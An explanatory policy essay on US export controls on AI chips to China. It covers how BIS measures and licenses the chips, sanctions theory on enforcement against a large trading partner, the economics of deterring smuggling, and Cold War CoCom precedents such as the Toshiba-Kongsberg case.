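# Enforcing AI chip export controls against a large trading partner

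## What are the controls on AI chips, and how would we know they work?

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get government permission before selling the most powerful AI chips to China. The stated purpose is to slow China's military use of AI while allowing most other trade to continue. Washington has since tightened the restrictions several times and loosened them at least twice, and people who follow them closely still disagree about whether they work. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how many chips smugglers move, but a good deal of it is about what counts as working.

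### The goods and the agency

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to train and run large AI models. It performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of a neural network's computation. The Californian company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, including the H100, H200 and B200. To train a model, a developer links thousands of these chips in a data centre. Training produces a file of learned numbers called the model weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

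Someone has to ship a chip across a border, but model weights can be sent as a file. A customer can also rent chips in a foreign data centre and use them over a network (remote access), in which case neither the chips nor the weights need to move.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists what the act covers: exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties inside a foreign country. The controls therefore still apply to a chip after its first sale.

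### How a control operates

An exporter first checks whether its product is on BIS's list of controlled goods, which gives each item a code and a technical description. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them 4A090. If a chip's specifications match the entry, the exporter then checks the destination and the buyer. Before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a seller needed a licence to send such chips to roughly 40 countries, or to any company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence, even though Singapore was not among the 40 countries.

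A licence permits a particular export, re-export or transfer that the rules otherwise forbid. BIS publishes its policy for reviewing applications in advance. Under a "presumption of denial", applicants should expect refusal, which in practice is close to a ban. BIS may approve or refuse applications that are subject to "case-by-case review".

The Entity List instead names organisations that nobody may send controlled US goods to without a licence. Because the restrictions apply by name, a listed company can get round them for a while by setting up an affiliate that BIS has not yet identified. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes several suspected affiliates of the Chinese technology company Huawei that operated with few or no restrictions until BIS listed them in December 2024.

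Most advanced chips are made in Asia, so a rule that covered only American-made goods would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. According to the National Law Review (2026), a foreign-made 3A090 chip that is under US jurisdiction remains under it after a foreign manufacturer puts the chip into a board or server.

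Under the January 2026 policy, BIS considers applications to ship an H200 from the United States to a buyer in China case by case. If the same H200 is already in a third country, sending it on to China is a re-export, and the presumption of denial applies.

These controls rely heavily on the seller. BIS expects exporters to check their customers and to stop when they meet a "red flag", a published warning sign such as a buyer who will not say where the goods are going. Ignoring a red flag does not protect an exporter, because "knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

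### How the rules measure a chip

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS uses a number called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula doubles this rate because the industry counts each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies.

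For the H100, in the version built for large servers, Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that speeds up the arithmetic by skipping zeros, and a footnote in an H100 datasheet from Nvidia (2024) says to halve the numbers without it. The BIS formula counts only the figure without sparsity. So the calculation is 1,979 / 2 ≈ 989, and 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800. Using 8-bit numbers gives the same answer, since the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. (Where the formats disagree, the highest TPP counts.)

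The October 2023 rule put any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more in its top tier. The H100 has more than three times that. BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could sell smaller chips, each below 4,800, and let the buyer use more of them. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 on 400 square millimetres has a density of 6, which is above the cut-off of 5.92, so it is also in the top tier. A chip with the same TPP on 1,000 square millimetres falls into a lower tier, which has a wider choice of licence exceptions.

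Companies can design chips to fall below any set of thresholds. A chip with a TPP of 2,300 and a density of 3 is outside both tiers, and Nvidia designed the H20 for China with roughly those specifications. TPP also doesn't account for memory, which matters because a fast processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly. BIS has since added memory limits alongside TPP.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

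- October 2022: BIS required licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips, supercomputers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment. The rule caught a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- October 2023: BIS dropped the data-exchange test, brought in the thresholds just described, and extended the licence requirement to about 40 more countries through which chips might reach China.
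- December 2024: BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds AI chips, and applied a foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. It also put 140 more companies on the Entity List, by the count of CSIS.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with country allocations for chips and a new control on model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce it, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* records.
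- 2025 and January 2026: The government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025 and agreed in July to grant the licences. In December President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could have the much stronger H200, and in January BIS replaced the presumption of denial for that class of chip with case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS extended licensing to chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

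The January 2026 policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That TPP limit is more than four times the level at which the 2023 rule started to treat a chip as too powerful to sell.

### The trade around the controls

AI chips are one item in a very large trade in goods. The United States exported $2.2 trillion of goods in 2025 and imported $3.4 trillion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Annual 2025 Press Highlights* (2026). Newsday (2026), citing official figures, put the goods deficit with China at $202 billion, nearly 32% less than the year before. *The US trade deficit in goods widened in 2025* (Black Belt News Network, 2026) reports that imports from China fell by 30%.

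That was the smallest deficit with China in more than two decades, and Bloomberg's *Trump's Tariffs Send US Trade Deficit With China to 21-Year Low* (2026) attributes the shift to tariffs. But the two economies have not decoupled. The deficit with China was still larger than the record deficits with Mexico ($196.9 billion) and Vietnam ($178.2 billion). Imports from China equal the deficit plus US exports to China, so they exceeded $202 billion, which is about 6% of all US imports.

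The United States also cannot run these controls alone. ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan make chipmaking machines, Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea make the memory, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced processors, and Siemens in Germany owns one of the main suppliers of chip-design software. China is a major trading partner for all five economies, so each one risks losing sales if its government joins a restriction.

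### Four tests of whether a control works

Someone who says that an export control works could be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Compliance: sellers obey the rule. They classify their goods correctly, apply for licences and turn away buyers whom they may not serve. Licence files, company audits and prosecutions bear on this.
2. Leakage: few restricted goods reach the restricted users by other routes, such as smugglers, front companies or a dishonest reseller in a third country. The legal term for this movement is diversion. A count of diverted chips means little until somebody sets it against the number that the buyers wanted, or the number that they already had.
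3. Cost and delay: what does get through costs the buyer more, or comes later. Black-market prices are evidence here, and so is the age of the chips on offer.
4. Capability: the restricted country ends up less capable than it would have been without the control.

We can judge whether a control was obeyed by measuring compliance and leakage, and whether it achieved its aim by measuring capability. Cost and delay link the two, because a control that leaks may still limit capability if every leaked chip is expensive and arrives late.

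The capability test matters most but is the hardest to apply, because it compares China's progress with what it would have been without the controls, which nobody can observe. China could advance rapidly even if the controls slowed it down, and it could lag for other reasons. Buyers who expect a rule also stockpile before it takes effect, and a country drawing on its stocks will look unaffected for a year or two. BIS gave this as a reason for acting quickly in 2022, arguing that six months' notice would have given Chinese companies time to stockpile, but CSIS reports evidence of significant stockpiling anyway.

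A control could also build up the industry it was meant to hold back. After the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on to BIS a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that the United States imposes alone. If the warning is right, the same rule could lower China's capability in 2024 and raise it in 2034, so any assessment of whether it worked would depend on the year in which it was made.

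The first year of the controls shows that a rule can pass the tests of compliance and leakage and still fall short on capability. The October 2022 rule covered only chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the links on its two leading chips, the A100 and the H100, and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and the H800. The A800 ran at 400 gigabytes per second, according to CSIS, which judges that both modified chips still offered considerable capabilities. Nvidia had complied with the rule as written, and the sales were not leakage because no restricted chip had changed hands. The slower links presumably put Chinese developers at some disadvantage when they connected thousands of chips. But Chinese companies could buy strong AI chips openly until BIS brought both chips under control in October 2023, so the rule limited capability far less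 than its drafters had intended.

No customs officer or chip-tracking device could have prevented that, because the fault was in where BIS had drawn the line. A control can also leak badly and still have some effect. CSIS cites investigative reports of smuggling operations with single orders above $100 million. That is plainly a failure on leakage, but if the buyers paid well over the normal price and waited months, the control still hindered them.

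The H200 decision also makes the smuggling figures harder to interpret. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that selling the chip under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is a different aim from keeping computing power out of Chinese hands. A buyer who can get a licensed H200 has less reason to pay a smuggler for one, so smuggling could fall after January 2026 while the amount of American computing power in China rises.

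## Why is a large trading partner harder to restrict?

A government that forbids sales to another country takes revenue away from its own companies. Few people at home will mind if that country buys little, but if it is one of their largest customers, the companies will lobby against the rule and foreign competitors will try to take over the sales. The government then has to decide how strictly to enforce the rule.

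Political scientists studied this problem long before AI chips existed, mainly by studying economic sanctions. They call the country that imposes sanctions the sender and the country subject to them the target, and they usually count sanctions as a success if the target gives in to a demand. With chip controls, the United States mainly wants to keep China from getting computing power, which it could do without China conceding anything. So findings about enforcement apply to chip controls better than findings about concessions do.

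### The sender's own firms

Bapat and Kwon (2014), in *When Are Sanctions Effective?*, asked when a sender will enforce its sanctions against its own firms. They answered with a game-theoretic model, in which each player chooses in light of what the others are likely to do. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The sender's government decides whether to impose sanctions on the target.
2. It also decides how strictly to police its own firm, which would rather keep selling.
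3. Strict policing deprives the target of the firm's goods. But foreign competitors can move in, and the firm may never win those customers back. Lax policing protects the firm and leaves the target with most of its supplies.
4. The target weighs the cost of holding out against the cost of conceding. If it expects lax policing, it has little reason to concede.

Bapat and Kwon conclude that sanctions are most likely to succeed when the sanctioning country's firms hold a moderate share of the target's market compared with foreign competitors.

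A threat to restrict exports can fail if the sender supplies either too little or too much of the target's market, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the target would lose 25 units by conceding, and 1 unit for every percentage point of its market that the sender supplies if it lost those goods. Below a 25% share, the target would rather do without the goods than concede. Suppose also that the concession is worth 50 units to the sender's government, and that strict policing would lose the government 1 unit of business per percentage point. Above a 50% share, the government would lose more by enforcing the restrictions than the concession is worth, so the target can expect lax enforcement. The threat is both painful enough and believable only when the share is between 25% and 50%.

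Now make the target a bigger customer. Say each point of market share is worth twice as much to the sender's firms, so that policing costs 2 per point, while the target feels the loss no more than before relative to the size of its economy. The upper limit falls from 50% to 25%, and the range in which sanctions work disappears. Nothing about customs or smuggling has changed. The government simply has more to lose from enforcing its own rule. (A government that cares more about the goal can restore the range. If the concession were worth 100 to it, the upper limit would be back at 50%.)

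Bapat and Kwon also find that governments are likely to impose sanctions only when the conditions do not favour success. The example suggests two possible reasons. In the middle range, if the target believes the threat, it should concede before the sanctions start, so the sender never has to impose them. At a 10% share, a government that wants to be seen to act can easily police the sanctions, but the target won't concede.

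Bapat and Kwon tested the model's implications with the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data set, which includes threats as well as imposed sanctions. A list of imposed sanctions alone would leave out every target that gave in to a threat, and so would make sanctions look less effective than they are.

The decision to allow H200 sales looks like what one would expect from the model. Kessler's point about the American technology ecosystem is about the competitiveness of the sender's firms. One case is weak evidence, though, and the administration may have had other motives.

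The model also assumes that enforcement hurts the sender's firms, and the evidence for that is mixed. In *Navigating Targeted Sanctions*, Bai and Li followed 545 American companies, made up of Huawei suppliers and comparable firms, from 2015 to 2023. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Existing suppliers did not have a significantly lower return on assets (profit relative to what the company owns) than their peers, whether they left Huawei after the listing or stayed. Companies that started supplying Huawei after the listing had a return on assets 4 to 5 percentage points higher than their peers.

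A typical supplier may still have lost money by dropping Huawei. Suppliers with more customers in Huawei's industry were more likely to leave, so those that left were largely the ones that could bear the loss. The rules also let some sales to Huawei continue under licence. A restriction on a whole country, by contrast, removes many of the other customers a supplier might have turned to. Bai and Li cite an earlier study by Allen, who found that the stock returns of American companies supplying the restricted Chinese technology firms fell by 2.2% after adjusting for risk. Investors therefore expected damage, even if it is hard to find in the later accounts, and a government under pressure from its companies will hear about the expected losses first.

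### Allies who change their minds

The historical record is surprisingly discouraging about countering foreign competition by getting competitors' governments to restrict sales too. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, pointed to at least four studies in which the successful episodes were those with the least cooperation among the countries imposing sanctions.

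Drezner considered two kinds of explanation for why sanctions by coalitions run into trouble. One is that bargaining may fail, either because senders look for allies mainly in disputes that the target will never concede, or because a coalition can no longer compromise once it has agreed on a demand. The other is that enforcement may fail because coalitions agree on sanctions and then don't keep them up. He tested both on sanctions from 1914 to 1990, using 110 episodes for the main test.

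The bargaining explanations fit the evidence poorly. For instance, cooperation was no more common in territorial disputes or between hostile countries. The enforcement explanation fit much better. Without the backing of an international organisation, more cooperation went with smaller concessions by the target (significant at the 1% level). With such backing, cooperation helped, though this finding is less certain. The difference the backing made was significant at the 5% level for the size of the concession, but narrowly missed that level (p = 0.065) for Drezner's other measure, whether the target met the sender's demand. Only 10 of the 110 episodes involved significant cooperation.

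Enforcement can fail when private traders smuggle goods. After the United Nations imposed trade sanctions on Yugoslavia in 1992, smugglers were active enough that, by one report, more than a thousand loaded trucks a week passed between Macedonia and Serbia. Enforcement can also fail when a government openly resumes trade, which Drezner calls backsliding. After the United States stopped grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, Argentina accepted a Soviet offer of 25% above the market price, and other exporters followed.

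Drezner's results suggest that these coalitions fail mainly because of backsliding, not smuggling. The target's economic losses grew with the number of countries taking part, from about 1% of national product with no cooperation to about 3.6% with significant cooperation. Losses should not have grown this way if smuggling had undermined the coalitions. The targets held out anyway, presumably because they expected the coalition to break up if they waited.

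A coalition that inflicts losses without winning a concession has failed by Drezner's measure, but it may still be doing what chip controls require, since their aim is denial. The coalition still has to last, however, and Drezner's account of why coalitions break up applies to chips with little adjustment. Companies that sell to the target lobby for exceptions. Each government watches the others for signs of weakening, because none wants to keep forgoing sales after the others have resumed them. An international organisation can steady such a group by compensating members that lose trade, reassuring each member about the others' commitment, and giving ministers an excuse to refuse their own exporters. Today's chip controls rest largely on national rules and American persuasion, which is close to what Drezner means by an ad hoc coalition. A large target makes such a coalition harder to hold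 together because it can offer each wavering member more.

Countries outside the coalition can also profit. In his *Introduction for Busted Sanctions*, the political scientist Bryan Early distinguishes countries that help a target for money, mostly through trade, from those that do so for political reasons, mostly through aid. Merchants in Dubai shipped American goods to Iran for profit, while the Soviet Union gave Cuba huge amounts of aid for political reasons.

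Early argued in his dissertation, *Trading with Sanctioned States*, that a sanctioning country's allies are under some circumstances more likely to increase their trade with the target. Early's *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* makes the stronger claim that close allies are more likely than other states to help the target evade sanctions. A plausible reason is that allies already have good access to the sanctioning country's goods and less fear of punishment. Later work with a different statistical model has changed some of the field's central findings, so it is safer to treat the claim about allies as a warning than as a rule. The claim still suggests that a friendly trading hub with a large electronics business deserves at least as much attention as a hostile state.

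### When a supplier has no rivals

Since 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman have argued that trade can be a source of power for the sender as well as a weakness. Global networks of finance, data and production tend to run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and shut others out. Shutting others out depends on a chokepoint, a stage of supply held by so few firms that a buyer refused there has no ready alternative. On this view, who could replace the supplier matters much more than the total volume of trade between two countries.

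AI chips are much harder to replace than grain. One exporter's wheat is about as good as another's. For such interchangeable goods, Drezner cites a result from trade theory that a country imposing sanctions needs more than half of the productive capacity before it can worsen the target's terms of trade on its own. The most advanced chips and the machines that make them come from a handful of companies, and other suppliers can't easily increase production to make up for lost supply.

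A chokepoint solves only half of the problem Bapat and Kwon describe, though. With no foreign competitor to fill the gap, restrictions do hurt the target. But a firm without rivals has most of the market, and therefore the most revenue to lose, so a chokepoint doesn't make its government any more willing to accept the lost revenue. The two arguments differ on whether lost sales go to a rival, which would cost the firm its lead as well as income. A government may find the loss easier to accept if the firm stays ahead.

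A chokepoint can also weaken over time, because a buyer who cannot get the best product has a strong incentive to fund an alternative.

At several chokepoints in chipmaking, one government wants the restriction but a firm from another country would lose money from it. The United States, for example, can pressure either ASML or the Dutch government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, uses this choice to introduce a more general model.

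In the model, a powerful country sells an input to a small one. Some firms in the small country depend entirely on that input. Others can also use a rival technology, which becomes more productive when the whole industry uses it. The powerful country wants these firms to drop the rival technology. It can threaten to cut off each firm separately or the whole small country at once.

To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, an industry might earn 100 from the rival technology if everyone uses it, but only 80 if the others drop it, because productivity would fall. The industry also earns 50 from the powerful country's input, and the rest of the economy earns 60 from that input.

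- Threatening the firms fails. Even if all the others drop the technology, it is still worth 80 to those that keep it, and they stand to lose only 50.
- Threatening the government succeeds. It would lose 50 + 60 = 110 by refusing, which is more than the 100 at stake.

The answer reverses if the input instead earns 85 for that industry and 10 for the rest of the economy. Each firm expects the others to give way, so it compares 80 from keeping the technology with 85 from the input, and gives way too. Unlike any single firm, the government takes into account that the technology is worth more when everyone keeps it, so it compares 100 from the technology with 95 from the input, and refuses.

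Pressure on the government makes sense when the powerful country's leverage lies mostly outside the industry it wants to change. Clayton and colleagues also find that pressure on the government becomes more attractive as the rival technology harms the powerful country more, while pressure on firms becomes more attractive as the benefits of shared use grow.

The analysis so far concerns recruiting a third country. It assumes a small economy that takes world prices as given and a government that doesn't prepare in advance to resist pressure on its firms. Neither assumption fits China, where the effect of shared use could even work against the United States. If controls push thousands of Chinese developers onto domestic chips at the same time, those chips will probably gain better software and more experienced users.

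### When smuggling pays

Even a determined government with loyal allies has to deal with people who break the law for money. A short calculation shows how often it has to catch them.

A smuggler buys goods worth V and resells them to a forbidden buyer at a premium m, so that a premium of 50% means m = 0.5. If nobody catches him, he gains mV. If the authorities do, which happens with probability p, he loses the goods and pays a fine of 2V, a total loss of 3V. His expected profit is

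(1 − p) × mV − p × 3V

which is positive as long as p is below m / (3 + m). At a premium of 50% that is 0.5 / 3.5, or about 14%. At 100% it is 1 / 4, or 25%. The table adds two other premiums and two other fines.

| Premium | Detection rate needed, no fine | Fine of 2V | Fine of 10V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 33% | 14% | 4% |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 8% |
| 200% | 67% | 40% | 15% |

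Tighter controls make chips scarcer in the target country and raise the premium that smugglers earn, so the authorities have to catch a larger share of smugglers to keep smuggling unprofitable. Suppose they catch 20% of smugglers, seize their chips, and fine them twice the chips' value. At a 50% premium, someone who smuggles $1 million worth of chips loses $200,000 on average. If a stricter rule pushes the premium to 100%, the same shipment earns $200,000 on average.

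*Coalition Formation in Coercive Trade* (Wang, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which a third country buys restricted goods and chooses how much to re-export to the target. The chance of detection rises with the amount re-exported. A tighter control reduces re-exports if that chance rises steeply, but can increase them if it barely rises. Stronger enforcement against the third country reduces them in either case. The model is purely theoretical, but it gives a reason to measure how much the chance of detection rises as more goods pass through a smuggling route.

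A large volume of legal trade also makes smuggling harder to catch. If inspectors choose shipments at random, they have to open a quarter of all shipments to catch a quarter of the smuggled ones. That may be feasible at a quiet border, but with a partner that trades hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of goods a year, inspectors need tips, sales records or some other way of knowing where to look.

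The simple calculation assumes that the smuggler is risk-neutral (he cares only about average profit), doesn't risk prison, and pays nothing for bribes, front companies or shipping. A more cautious smuggler, or one who faced prison or these expenses, would give up at a lower detection rate. The calculation also assumes that the authorities can collect the fine. A shell company in a third country can shut down before paying, and then the "no fine" column applies, where deterrence requires a detection rate of 33% at a 50% premium and 50% at a 100% premium.

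The calculation assumes that the authorities seize the goods before the buyer receives them. If investigators discover the smuggling only after the sale, the smuggler keeps his profit of mV and pays only the fine, so smuggling pays until p reaches m / 2. At a 100% premium, investigators would have to catch half of all smugglers instead of a quarter to make smuggling unprofitable, and the buyer would have the chips whether or not the smuggler was caught.

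## What did the Cold War embargo achieve?

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union and its satellites through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). People cite CoCom both as proof that export controls work and as proof that they leak, and there is decent evidence for each claim.

### An embargo without a treaty

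CoCom was an informal body that met in Paris. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement". No treaty bound its members, so a government that ignored a decision broke no law. By 1989 CoCom had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO.

Delegates kept three common lists, covering nuclear items, munitions, and "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and machine tools. A member could request an exception to sell a listed item by arguing that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to use it for military purposes. Exceptions required unanimous approval, so every member had a veto. The United States used its veto most often, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*.

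Each national government licensed its own exporters and prosecuted its own offenders. CoCom had a permanent staff of about a dozen people, and before 1976 it had no computer system, intelligence capability or military advisers, so it could hardly check what members told it. In the early years, the United States could threaten to withdraw aid from its allies under a 1951 law, which cut off any country that let strategic goods through to the communist bloc.

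The United States also controlled re-exports of its goods, as it does today. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, no other CoCom member did. Once a machine had gone from Japan or France to a buyer outside CoCom, the exporting country's government had little legal control over where it went next.

Requests for exceptions rose into the thousands a year in the 1970s, during the easing of tensions known as détente. American companies benefited from exceptions too. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, recount that the Nixon administration let Bryant Grinder sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. The sale was within the rules, as were Nvidia's sales of the A800.

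### A stricter list for China

After China entered the Korean War, the allies set up a second committee, ChinCom, which for a few years barred sales to China that CoCom would have allowed to the Soviet Union. Officials called the gap between the two lists of banned goods the China differential.

The differential became hard to defend after the fighting in Korea stopped in 1953. China could get many of the goods through the Soviet Union, which could buy them legally, so British and Japanese exporters were giving up sales for little benefit. In 1957 Britain announced that it would stop applying the differential. Other members followed, and ChinCom became part of CoCom. The United States kept its own stricter embargo until President Nixon's opening to China in the 1970s, so for well over a decade its allies could sell China things that American companies could not.

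China traded very little with market economies in those years, so the episode counts against the view that allies drop out only when a lot of trade is at stake.

### What got through

The fullest account of Soviet acquisitions is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). According to Lind and Mastanduno, it drew on documents that a KGB engineer had passed to the West. The report describes two Soviet programmes. In one, weapons designers requested particular Western documents and samples from a central commission, which assigned the requests to spies and other collectors. In the other, the trade ministry and intelligence officers acquired production equipment in bulk, often through Western middlemen.

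One of these middlemen, a West German named Richard Mueller, at one time had more than 75 firms in six countries. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviets seven American VAX computers, which were useful for designing chips, through dummy companies in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the equipment on the way.

Export controls mainly target bulk buying. They can do little about documents, since about 90% of the roughly 100,000 that Soviet collectors gathered each year were unclassified.

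The best-known figure on leakage comes from John McMahon, the deputy director of the CIA, who said in 1982 that the Soviets had obtained about 75% of their militarily significant Western technology through their intelligence services. A separate CIA estimate put the share at about 70% for the technology most vital to Soviet weapons. Both are shares of what the Soviets obtained, not of what they wanted. McMahon's figure also included information that Soviet officers had collected openly. The CIA had a reason to stress the role of spies, because it was urging American companies to guard against them.

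Comparing what arrived with what the Soviets had asked for is more informative. In the early 1980s Soviet designers submitted more than 3,500 requests a year. The collectors met about a third of them, at least in part, and the rest stayed open. If every open request had a one-in-three chance of being met each year, the average wait would be three years, and about 70% of requests, or 1 − (2/3)³, would be met within three years. Real requests varied in difficulty, so presumably the easy ones were met quickly and some were never met. But on these numbers the West was delaying Soviet acquisitions much more than it was preventing them. The Office of the Secretary of Defense took the unmet requests as a strong sign that export controls and other security measures had some effect, which supported the case of officials who wanted more such measures.

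By the same account, Western technology helped about 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year. The help was often modest. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said the Soviets shortened or skipped stages of research in 27% of the projects and raised the technical level in 66% (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

The report's most alarming estimate was that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by 1985. It attributed the change largely to Western chipmaking equipment, since the Soviets had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces. It did not explain how the lead had been measured. The report is unsigned, but the CIA probably wrote it. In *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, tells the recipient that he may find "the graphics and style familiar". Weinberger, whose department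 wanted tighter controls, used the report to argue that the West was subsidising the Soviet military build-up.

An earlier estimate from the Pentagon is hard to reconcile with this one. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's work on export controls, wrote that the controls had contributed to an American lead in electronics of about two to five years. If he was right, the lead had not shrunk by 1985. The two estimates may measure different things, since a country can be close behind in designing chips but far behind in mass-producing them. Mountain also had an interest in defending the controls he had worked on. Still, such a large disagreement about the starting gap is a good reason to distrust the claim that the Soviets narrowed it by six years in a decade.

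The economist Philip Hanson concluded in a long 1981 study of Soviet technology imports that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities, because it helped delay their development. The evidence doesn't support a much more precise conclusion.

The Soviets caused part of the delay themselves. Installing unfamiliar equipment put factory managers' quotas at risk. Hanson found that the managers of one chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. The Soviet Union would probably still have lagged if it had been able to buy freely, so only some of the gap can be credited to CoCom.

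### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, began selling computer-controlled milling machines and their control equipment to the Soviet Union. CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, but the licence paperwork disguised it. Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that were not on the lists, and Norway's trade ministry recorded the Norwegian share as spare parts for a civilian plant. The suppliers kept updating the software at the Soviet site until 1984. According to Galeev and Sastry, the suppliers didn't even route the equipment through a third country.

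Toshiba had turned the Soviets down, but it reconsidered after learning that French firms were already selling them similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. The French government defended that sale, saying the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to build quieter submarine propellers. Lind and Mastanduno date the discovery to 1987, when American intelligence analysts noticed how advanced the propellers were and an investigation identified the suppliers. By then the Soviets had owned the machines for years.

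In response, members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with hammers at the Capitol. A 1988 trade act barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from exporting to the United States for three years, and barred them and the Toshiba parent company from American government contracts for the same period. It also authorised the Attorney General to sue foreign violators for the cost of restoring American military readiness. By one estimate, new equipment for tracking the quieter submarines could have cost up to $8 billion.

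Japan also changed its law. According to the National Academies, amendments in 1987 let the trade ministry restrict exports for international security reasons, whereas its earlier authority had covered economic ones. This may have done more for enforcement than the American penalties because, as a speaker at the Heritage Foundation pointed out, only Japanese law could have stopped Toshiba before the sale.

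The punishment was also unusual. Galeev and Sastry found no other evasion case that drew a strong American response, even though smugglers had moved American chipmaking equipment and computers that directly helped Soviet weapons design. They attribute the severity partly to American worries about competition from Japan. An exporter considering a sale in 1980, for example, would have had little reason to expect such a punishment.

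The Toshiba scandal came just as American companies were winning the argument for looser rules. A 1987 National Academy of Sciences report had estimated that the controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year, a figure quoted in IATP's *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*. According to Multinational Monitor (1987), the report galvanised the reformers, but the Toshiba affair set them back. In the 1988 act, Congress raised the penalties for breaking multilateral controls but confined the controls more narrowly to technology with military applications.

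### Selling computers under supervision

False descriptions are much less useful to a buyer if someone will inspect the machine after the sale. Western governments made such inspections a condition of selling a few very powerful computers. In the early 1970s the British company ICL sold two large computers to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov, with arrangements for Western staff to check how the institute used them. In the late 1980s the United States let India buy a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting but limited who could use it and for what.

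Supercomputers suited this treatment because there were few of them, they were hard to move, and they needed maintenance that the supplier could withhold. A buyer that would need spare parts later had a reason to keep its promises.

The weakness of inspection was that it was hard to judge what a computer was being used for. A program that models airflow can serve a weather forecaster or a missile designer, and an inspector reading the usage log may not be able to tell which. In 1977 the United States refused to sell a Control Data Cyber 76 for Soviet weather forecasting, partly out of concern about military use.

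An inspector could visit a large cluster of AI chips in much the same way. Loose chips are harder to inspect, since a smuggler can carry valuable ones in a shoebox.

### The gas pipeline

In the early 1980s, European companies had contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. Washington opposed the project, and after Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying it. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that made equipment under American licences, including equipment already under contract.

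A month before the first sanctions, American intelligence agencies estimated how wider restrictions would affect the Soviet Union. The questions that turned out to matter were how to secure Western cooperation, how to stop leaks and what the restrictions would cost Western economies, all of which the estimate's introduction lists as outside its scope (CIA, 1981).

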